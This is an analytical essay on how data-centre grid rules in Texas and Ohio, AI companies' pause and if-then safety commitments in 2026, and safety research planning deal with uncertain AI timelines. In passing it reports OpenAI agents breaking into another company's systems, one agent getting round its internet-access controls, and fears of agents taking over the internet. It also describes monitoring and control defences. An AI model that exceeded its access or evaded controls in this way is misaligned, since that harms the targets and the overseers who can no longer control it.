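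The audit has more than 250 questions, including on tax breaks and effects on local communities. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of projects had replied by early December, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to publish their answers. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later. The halt may continue after that, because the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised her own moratorium.

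Ohio paused too, for more than two years, so the difference between the states is how they test developers. A questionnaire can reveal who owns a project and how much water it needs, but answering 250 questions costs a speculator less than signing a twelve-year contract. A halt also delays serious developers. Texas is moving towards Ohio's approach. In November the commission's staff proposed a standard contract with minimum bills based on the peak power a customer reserves.

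The rules for deposits could work against this. Under a draft rule in August, a developer that withdrew would have got back only 20% of what remained of its deposit after costs. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggests that the commission might relax the rule. A large forfeit discourages speculators from joining the queue, but it also gives those already in it a reason to stay.

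### Connecting sooner by using less at the peak

A utility can sometimes put off deciding whether to build. Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts. Existing customers use at most 700 for most of the year but 950 in the hottest 100 hours. A 250-megawatt data centre that needs full power all the time would have to wait for a new line. If it agrees to drop to 50 megawatts in those 100 hours, the utility can connect it now. The data centre gives up less than 1% of its electricity over the year, and the utility can still build the line once it knows the customer will stay.

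Google has a contract with Indiana Michigan Power, another AEP company, to use less power when the grid is short of supply, which is known as demand response. Texas requires something similar without offering a faster connection in return. Under Senate Bill 6, when utilities have to impose blackouts, they must cut off non-critical large customers that connected after 2025. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell some customers with backup generators to use less power from the grid.

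Google has also offered to pay to get power sooner. T&D World's *Google, Ohio Power Propose $10.8M Voluntary Transmission Upgrade Initiative* describes an offer by Google to fund better wires on a line that AEP Ohio already plans to rebuild. Google would get 24 megawatts about two years early, at $450,000 per megawatt. If Google's plans changed, other customers would still have the better line and would not have paid the extra cost.

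### Who pays for a wrong forecast

The Ohio tariff changes the result of the plant example. A full plant costs $800 million more than half a plant, and that money is wasted if the data centre never opens. If the developer must cover 85% of it, or $680 million, the utility's other customers lose only $120 million. Building the full plant is then cheaper for them once the chance of the data centre opening passes 23%, instead of 67%.

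The developer now has to consider how confident it is in its own forecast. If it would make $300 million from a data centre that opens, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of opening is above 69%. A developer that is 90% sure expects to gain $202 million. A developer that has asked five utilities for power but will build in only one place has a 20% chance of building at each, and would expect to lose $484 million on each contract it signed. The utility and the regulator don't need their own view of AI's growth, because they can learn from which developers are willing to risk their own money on it.

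Everyone else still bears some of the risk. If a data centre closed as soon as it opened, its minimum payments over twelve years would equal about nine years of full payments. That is less than a quarter of the cost of a line paid off evenly over forty years, though utilities collect more in the early years because of interest. Collateral covers only half the minimum payments if the developer goes bankrupt, and a slump in AI could bankrupt several developers at once. A contract that starts in 2030 would end in 2042, four years after Ord's median date for transformative AI, with 28 years of payments on the line still to be collected.

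## Promises by AI companies to slow down or stop

AI companies have made promises about events whose timing they cannot predict. They have paid no deposit to back these promises, whereas a data-centre developer in Ohio loses money it has already put up if it abandons its plans. Many of the promises are if-then commitments, in which a company names a dangerous capability in advance and promises to pause or add safeguards if one of its models reaches it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped popularise the idea, gave an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that ordinary users couldn't get that help from it.

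### Why such promises cost little at first

Managers who expect dangerous AI in 2027 and managers who expect it in 2050 can sign the same if-then commitment, because it takes effect only if the danger appears. Until then the company pays for some tests and the staff who run them, so the commitment looks like a nearly free hedge against dangerous AI arriving soon.

The commitment may even bring early benefits that make up for its drawbacks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the same practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top".

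The larger cost of such a promise comes when its condition is met, and by then the company has usually grown. Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows by 47% a quarter, all of that growth depends on new models, and a six-week delay puts the company half a quarter behind. Its revenue would be about 17.5% lower than it would have been, until it caught up. At that growth rate, its next quarter's revenue would be $25 billion, and 17.5% of that is about $4.4 billion. In 2024, its revenue was $386 million for the whole year, and 17.5% of an average quarter was about $17 million.

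The estimate is probably too high, because existing models also win new customers. But the promise became roughly 250 times more expensive to keep in two years, and the company had already benefited from making it. A board may therefore have good reasons to abandon the promise when it applies, even if it was right to approve it in 2023.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made the most dramatic of these promises in its Charter (2018). It feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

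By 2026, Anthropic was a plausible candidate for the rival project that OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with and start assisting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and have sometimes taken their own approach to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. That is very close to the Charter's example of what might trigger the promise, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

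OpenAI has never announced that the clause applies, and it can easily argue that it doesn't. The clause applies only if a rival is ahead, so OpenAI can reject it as long as it believes it is level or ahead itself. OpenAI also decides whether a rival shares its values and how likely that rival is to succeed. It has given up nothing because of the clause, and nobody can show that it broke the promise. In its November 2026 statement on superintelligence, OpenAI called for a competitive industry in which many companies can succeed, rather than a race with one winner. If OpenAI still meant to close down its own effort to help a rival, it would probably have said so there.

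### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published a much more specific promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models then on sale were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially easier than search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic would then need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its models advanced faster than these safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones.

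Anthropic ran the tests and judged the results itself. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It had the safeguards ready, so it didn't need to pause. Anthropic kept its promise, but the safeguards required some extra computing and led the model to refuse some legitimate requests.

Anthropic ended its promise to pause less than a year later, when a rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety plans and regular risk reports.

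Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had not followed its example with rules of their own, and it did not think it could meet the strictest security requirements without the rest of the industry. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

Critics objected that Anthropic had removed the part of the policy that mattered. The AI policy newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Chris Painter of METR told Time, in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that raised an alarm.

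The argument about careless rivals depends on how they respond to a pause. Suppose three companies each have a 3% chance of causing a disaster next year, so the total risk is about 9%. One pauses for long enough to cut its own risk to 1%. If the other two carry on as before, the total falls to 7%. If they rush to win its customers and their risk rises to 4% each, the total stays at about 9%. If all three pause, it falls to 3%. Nobody has measured how much rivals speed up, so Anthropic may be right, but it would also lose money by testing the claim.

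Another weakness of the new condition is that Anthropic decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and a company that is ahead has little reason to announce that its promise has taken effect.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems during a security test. On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI had required either step. The technology commentator Siegler, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers may not overtake, but noted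 that the companies had no formal agreement.

The same model was also the most serious test of OpenAI's own if-then commitment, a policy called the Preparedness Framework that sets capability thresholds. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level for hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. The commitment led to a partial pause and then to safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were good enough.

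OpenAI paused work again in September, more broadly than before. An agent in a training run got round the controls on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India, and OpenAI paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the decision to earlier incidents. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

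At the end of the month OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October.

OpenAI made real sacrifices when it stopped, which is evidence that a company under heavy competition can stop for a while. But apart from the August precaution, it stopped because something had gone wrong, not because a model had reached a capability it had named in advance. An organisation that relies on incidents as its signal to stop learns about a danger only after it has caused some harm, and has to hope the early incidents are small.

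### Calls for a joint slowdown

While OpenAI and Anthropic were making their own decisions, people at both were asking for rules that would apply to everyone. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI. According to Fudan University's summary of what appears to be the same report, one laboratory pausing alone would achieve much less because it would fall behind its rivals. A useful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to verify that they had.

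A blogger doubted Anthropic's pledge to pause if all its rivals did too. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), he pointed out that a pause is convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while its competitors stood still. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on AI companies from techtrenches.dev, said Anthropic would never have to keep the pledge because one rival would always refuse.

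In Pacing the Frontier, a statement published in July 2026, 1,386 staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, including ways for companies and countries to check on one another. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

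Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about how advanced AI goes wrong. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He thought a slowdown that gave safety research one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

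He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states such as China. Anthropic promised to take only the first step on its own. It has since begun working with embedded evaluators, so it has kept this promise so far.

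*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, and a joint slowdown could also be illegal, because competition authorities may treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law that required everyone to slow down would avoid the problem.

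Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, does not think the industry needs to slow down, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if it did. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that a slowdown would suit the AI companies themselves, because each new model costs more than the last and investors could see a clearer route to profit. If he is right, part of the companies' enthusiasm for a slowdown has nothing to do with safety, but the savings would also make a promise to slow down easier to keep.

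### Two announcements on 30 November

Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces its key paragraph. Anthropic had decided that it needed better security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) than it had to train its next generation of models. It therefore delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

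Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, so a six-week delay now forgoes about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

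UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic is using the delay. The company, which has about 5,300 employees, has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others will follow. It has fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the delay.

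Anthropic also no longer uses a new frontier model to help make later models more capable during the new model's first 14 days, though safety research is exempt. Amodei compares this to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking its word.

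Amodei wants the law to go further. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The same agency would set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. That would make the if-then commitment compulsory and take the judgement away from the company. He proposes no values for the thresholds.

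The wait would be more restrictive than it sounds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next major models 48 days later, on 9 November. If regulators had counted the September model as much more capable than the one before, the wait would have prevented Anthropic from using it to help develop the November models.

techtrenches.dev doubts that the voluntary delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and nobody will see the new one. Anthropic also decides when it has done enough. The commentary accepts that the company probably did move something, since it had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle the point, if Anthropic let them inspect the training schedule and publish what they found.

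Anthropic's shares closed almost 16% higher that day, at $106.45, despite the delay. An index provider added the company to its global indexes on the same day, which forces some funds to buy, and a broker began recommending the shares, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the essay.

OpenAI followed within hours with a statement proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

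To mark the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the word (or part of a word) that actually comes next, then over *N* of them

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower one. The measure needs no expert graders, and companies already calculate it. But the result depends on the text and on how a company divides it into words, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. Perplexity is also a poor measure of abilities that a model gains in later training, when it learns to carry out long tasks with tools. OpenAI's own pauses followed problems with abilities of this kind.

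OpenAI named no threshold, no agency to judge whether a company had passed one, and no penalty, but it wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. This promise goes even further than the Charter's but gives less detail about when it would apply.

By 2 December, leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had joined the call for limits, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the White House, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an established company shapes the rules to keep out competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok has answered this kind of charge by observing that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the public is watching the AI debate closely. Amodei would apply the rules only to the most advanced developers,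 but he does not define that group, so it's too early to know whether the rules would cover smaller companies.

### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A public company that delays its products has to answer to shareholders who invested to make money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, explains how the company has tried to protect itself from them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

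Two bodies hold most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company called Founder LLC holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The seven founders decide by majority how to use that share, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders on those matters.

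The Trust may not be able to make Anthropic keep a safety promise. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly but could appoint directors who would. Mowshowitz finds a larger gap in the prospectus, which lets the founders overrule the Trust if enough employees support them. He thinks the Trust looks capable of governing a company well but was not designed as a safety body. It will have more influence once enough founders have left, but that may be long after the important decisions have been made.

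Anthropic told investors that safety may cost them money. It may delay or abandon opportunities in order to serve its public purpose, and safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests even in the long term. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company may not be able to buy enough insurance, because a catastrophe caused by AI could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

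The prospectus is less reassuring about Anthropic's willingness to act alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic will adopt without the rest of the industry. The short delay it disclosed in the same document is an exception. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei wants a law to slow this process. Both positions make sense if Anthropic thinks it must keep pace with its competitors until a government stops everyone, but they leave little room for it to stop first.

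Anthropic also warned that its models might advance faster than its ability to test and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its concern that this could make safety incidents more likely and harm the business. That situation was the condition for a pause under the 2023 policy, but the prospectus treats it as a risk that shareholders accept when they buy.

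### Rehearsing a major incident

In October 2026 Axios reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing what they would do if an AI out of human control disrupted banks, telecommunications, or power and water supplies. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* summarises the report and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company works through a range of scenarios without treating any as inevitable.

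The exercises resemble Shell's scenarios of 1972. They are close to a robust action because, unlike with a promise to pause, a company that practises its response benefits whatever its competitors do, and the practice is also useful for smaller failures.

One subject of the exercises was how to explain an incident to Congress. The planners expected that Congress would probably try to slow or shut down AI development, and that it would find this difficult. A company that expects this reaction may have a reason to prepare its defence, but it also has a reason to propose workable rules now, because lawmakers who write them in a crisis will have less time to get them right.

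### Competition or vague promises

This record may exist because any one company would lose too much to competitors by keeping its word, or because the companies wrote their promises so loosely that they could not break them. The table compares what each company promised or did.

| Promise or action | Trigger | Who judged | Commercial cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first | OpenAI | None so far | OpenAI has never invoked it |
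| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | A model outruns its safeguards | Anthropic | Extra safeguards from 2025 | Anthropic made the pause conditional in 2026 |
| OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, 2026 | A model may have reached the highest level of hacking ability | OpenAI | Some internal work paused, restricted release | OpenAI released the model with limits |
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents attacked another company | OpenAI | Two weeks of some training, and a delayed large run | Training resumed |
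| OpenAI's September pause | Further incidents | OpenAI | "Real", but no figure given | OpenAI would resume once confident in its safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Concerns among OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | A planned October launch | OpenAI halted the rollout |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September 2026 | None, because the promise applied at once | Anthropic and the evaluators | Outsiders see confidential work | Begun |
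| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Security and alignment below a new standard | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Due to end in January at the earliest |

All but one of the last five rows show that a company can pause alone despite competition. Both companies stopped work without waiting for a rival, but not for long. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei believes it lost much of its lead of several months as a result. These delays are about as long as the gap between leading companies, or shorter. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but a promise to stop until a problem is solved has no time limit. Anthropic withdrew its open-ended promise and added the condition of a significant lead, as one would expect if competition was the reason.

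Vague wording is the better explanation for the Charter, which OpenAI has been able to ignore without giving anything up to keep it or admitting that it broke it. It also explains some of Anthropic's trouble, since the company said its tests could not determine whether a model was dangerous. But if a vague trigger had been the only problem, Anthropic would have written a clearer one, and it instead changed what it would do once the trigger was met.

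The two faults also make each other worse. A company under pressure will read an ambiguous test in its own favour. Its rivals expect this, so they have no reason to trust its promise and wait. In every row of the table but one, the company alone judged whether the condition had been met.

The recent pauses are not evidence that newer promises are more reliable. Companies mostly announced them when they paused or afterwards, so they never had to keep a difficult promise made years earlier. January will be a better test, because Anthropic must then decide whether its models meet the standard it set in November, with competitors several weeks closer to their next release.

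AI companies could make such promises more credible with deposits like those in Ohio. A company would place money with an independent body and forfeit it if evaluators found it had trained past a threshold. If breaking the promise were worth $4.4 billion, as in the earlier estimate, and evaluators had a 50% chance of noticing, the deposit would have to exceed $8.8 billion (4.4/0.5) to deter the company. Anthropic, with about $211 billion in cash after its flotation, could afford that. No AI company has offered such a deposit, and the scheme would still need a threshold clear enough for outsiders to judge.

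## How AI safety researchers and funders divide effort between early and late arrival

Anthropic's delay gives its safety researchers at least six more weeks, but nobody knows whether the field has two years left or thirty. AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, for instance by deceiving its developers or helping somebody build a weapon. They need to finish much of this work before transformative AI arrives. A researcher can test today's models this year, or start a doctorate and a line of research that will produce results in 2035. A donor can give money away now, or invest it and give more later.

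### The chance that slow work finishes in time

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people deciding how to divide their effort should have broad timelines, with probabilities spread over many years. Informed people disagree so widely that anyone with a narrow range has to assume nearly all the others are wrong. Forecasters known for early dates also have broad timelines. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would do so by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

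Ord thinks most of the world prepares too little for early arrival. He suspects that AI safety specialists prepare too little for late arrival, although he admits it is hard to know everything they are working on. He sees far more calls for work that would matter within a few years than for slow projects such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department.

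His test case is a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and influence anyone. He used to think it was too late to write another. But he gives transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In general,

value now = *V* × P(the project pays off before transformative AI arrives)

This is the earlier formula (1 − *p*)*V* + *pW*, with *W*, the project's value after a transformation, set to zero.

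Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast into US presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. The table shows how this affects slow projects, assuming that immediate work keeps its full value.

| Project pays off by | Value it keeps on Kokotajlo's forecast | How much better than immediate work it must be |
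|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 times |
| January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 times |
| January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 times |

On Ord's forecast, with a median of 2038, more than half of the value survives to January 2037, so the last project would need to be less than twice as good. The two forecasts differ partly because they are for different kinds of AI. Kokotajlo's date is for AI as good as top experts, while Ord's is for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, which would probably come later. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, so the figures in his column should now be lower.

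Counting later benefits as zero is harsh, because a capable AI could still use an unfinished research agenda to decide what to study. If the 2037 project delivered 30% of its value even when AI arrived first, it would keep on average 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.3), or 47%, of its value on Kokotajlo's forecast. It would then need to be only about twice as good as immediate work to match it. The guess about *W* matters about as much as the choice between the two forecasters.

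Ord estimates that somebody whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He points to Giving What We Can, a charity he co-founded in 2009 that has persuaded more than 10,000 people to give away part of their income. He also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI was too close. But these projects had time to succeed, and Giving What We Can would look like a mistake if transformative AI had arrived in 2015. The examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how often one finishes in time.

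### Early work is more neglected

Ord also accepts that an extra researcher achieves more today, because few people work on AI safety now and many more probably will later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

A rough calculation supports him. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from Forethought, puts the past growth of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. Suppose the safety field grows by 10% a year and the value of each contribution falls in proportion to the field's size. In five years the field will be 1.6 times as large, so a book published then will be worth 62% as much as one published now. The chance that it comes out too late reduces this to 50%. If the field grows by 25% a year, both effects together reduce the book's value to 26%, and most of the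 loss comes from the field's growth.

The calculation treats all work alike. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) distinguishes several ways that timing affects the value of work. People see distant problems poorly, which favours waiting, but it is easier to set a field's direction while it is small. Some research has to be done in order, so ten people cannot do in one year what one person does in ten. Training and recruitment should also come early, because trained people go on to train others. A book that brings people into the field might therefore be worth more than the calculation suggests.

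In the Forethought note, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor compare how much good the same effort would do if AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one is likely to go well, so they also estimated how well that future would go. For 2035, Taylor gave an 80% chance that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, 96% that the world avoids other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, 65% that people with good enough values have influence, and 55% that they then reflect and bargain well. The product is 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a near-best future.

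| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point is worth 29% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54% more on MacAskill's. A researcher should concentrate on 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by that much more in that case. Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers who can start now probably could. Donors should focus on dates closer to 2035, because money takes time to turn into trained people and new organisations. People who want to improve the future in other ways should plan for dates more than ten years away.

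The estimates support this advice only weakly. The two researchers' figures differ by a factor of three to five, and Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. The researchers also say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their advice to donors depends less on the table, because it follows from how slowly a field can absorb money.

### A plan for AGI by 2027

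Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), he imagined an AI company telling him that it expected AGI by 2027 and would follow his safety plan if the plan delayed it by no more than three months. He wanted to have a good answer and complained that no company had published a detailed plan.

He thought a plan had to achieve at least two things. The company must protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and from the model itself. It must also ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't secretly working against its developers. If it does both, the company can use that AI to do a century of human safety research in less than a year and make the next system safer.

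Hobbhahn cautiously assumed that researchers would make no breakthroughs, governments would agree on no major treaties, and AGI would resemble current models. He therefore prioritised security, monitoring and tests for deception. He wanted fundamental research to continue, but with two or three years left before AGI, he called it "too risky of a bet" to rely on.

A commenter called Akash replied that the plan left out governments. He wanted experts to demonstrate dangerous abilities to officials, and to have proposals ready for officials to use if they suddenly became worried. Another commenter thought Hobbhahn was too pessimistic, arguing that if a model's written reasoning were honest and its developer monitored it, that alone would very likely stop the first such system from deceiving anyone. Hobbhahn conceded that missing one of his measures would not make catastrophe certain, but said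 the risk would be higher than he would accept. A third commenter doubted that a plan for a few American companies could work at all, since one employee could leak a better training method and others could apply it to freely available models.

Hobbhahn's plan does not conflict with Ord's view. He asked only that readers give such early dates a chance of more than 10%, which justifies having a plan but not having everyone work on it. They disagree about how much of the work for early arrival would stay useful if AI came late. Those who concentrate on early arrival argue that most of it would, whereas slow work is useless if AI comes early. This is true of security, which is close to a robust action, but less true of techniques designed for one kind of model. Ord notes that today's language models didn't exist nine years ago, and that other companies may lead by 2035. In *The optimal timing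 of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed that only 1–30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050.

### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Google DeepMind has tried to design safety work that does not depend on when powerful AI arrives. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They want their approach to be "anytime", a computer science term for an algorithm that gives a usable answer whenever it is interrupted and a better one if it runs longer. They favour safeguards that engineers can quickly add to current methods of building models.

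These safeguards form two lines of defence against a model with harmful goals. The first is better training, in which AI helps people judge a model's answers when they become too difficult for people to check alone. The second is meant to work even if training has failed. It restricts what the model can reach and monitors what it does, as an employer might with an employee who could be a spy.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they would be ready in time. Suppose a quick method removes 40% of the risk whenever AI arrives, and a slow one removes 90% but will not be ready until January 2033. On Kokotajlo's forecast, the slow method has a 37% chance of being ready in time, so it removes 33% of the risk on average, and the quick one is better. On Ord's forecast, that chance is above 50%, so the slow method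 removes more than 45% on average and is better. The anytime approach is therefore partly a bet on early arrival, although its quick methods would still be of some use if AI arrived later.

The plan also depends on AI improving in steps. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities will not jump suddenly, so their researchers can find mistakes in one generation of models before building the next. They prepare for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new dangers of superintelligence for later. Progress can be fast as long as the steps come in order. If AI doubles the speed of research, people have half as long to react at each step, so researchers may hand more of the safety work to AI.

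In 2025, DeepMind described that acceleration as plausible, and METR's work inside Anthropic suggests it has begun. DeepMind's leadership has since joined calls for limits on AI development. Limits would give its researchers more time at each step, which would help even a team whose methods were ready.

### Anthropic's portfolio

Anthropic hedged against uncertainty about how hard AI will be to make safe, rather than when it will arrive. Its March 2023 statement of its views on safety described three possibilities. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely enough, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a lot of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and persuade the world to stop developing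 it.

Anthropic did not know whether the optimistic, intermediate or pessimistic case was true, so it planned research that would be useful in more than one. Studying the inner workings of models might make them safer in the intermediate case, and in the pessimistic case might show that they can't be made safe. If the optimistic case is right, much of this work is an unnecessary precaution.

The danger of a safety problem depends on both its difficulty and when AGI arrives, and a research portfolio that covers a range of difficulties doesn't by itself cover a range of dates, or vice versa. An intermediate problem that takes ten years to solve is as dangerous as an impossible one if AGI arrives in five. Amodei's call for a slowdown is based on the view that time is scarce. Since 2023, Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, which removed a protection for the harder cases, but it has also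 recently moved engineers to safety work, which helps in every case.

### Giving now or investing for later

Donors, unlike researchers, can invest their resources and use them later. The economist Philip Trammell made the case for long waits in a podcast interview published by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* A gift of $1,000, invested at 5% a year, would grow to more than $125,000 in a century and $17 million in two. Later donors will also know more, just as today's donors know about germs and bed nets, which donors in 1820 did not. The present is also unlikely to be the time when money could do the most.

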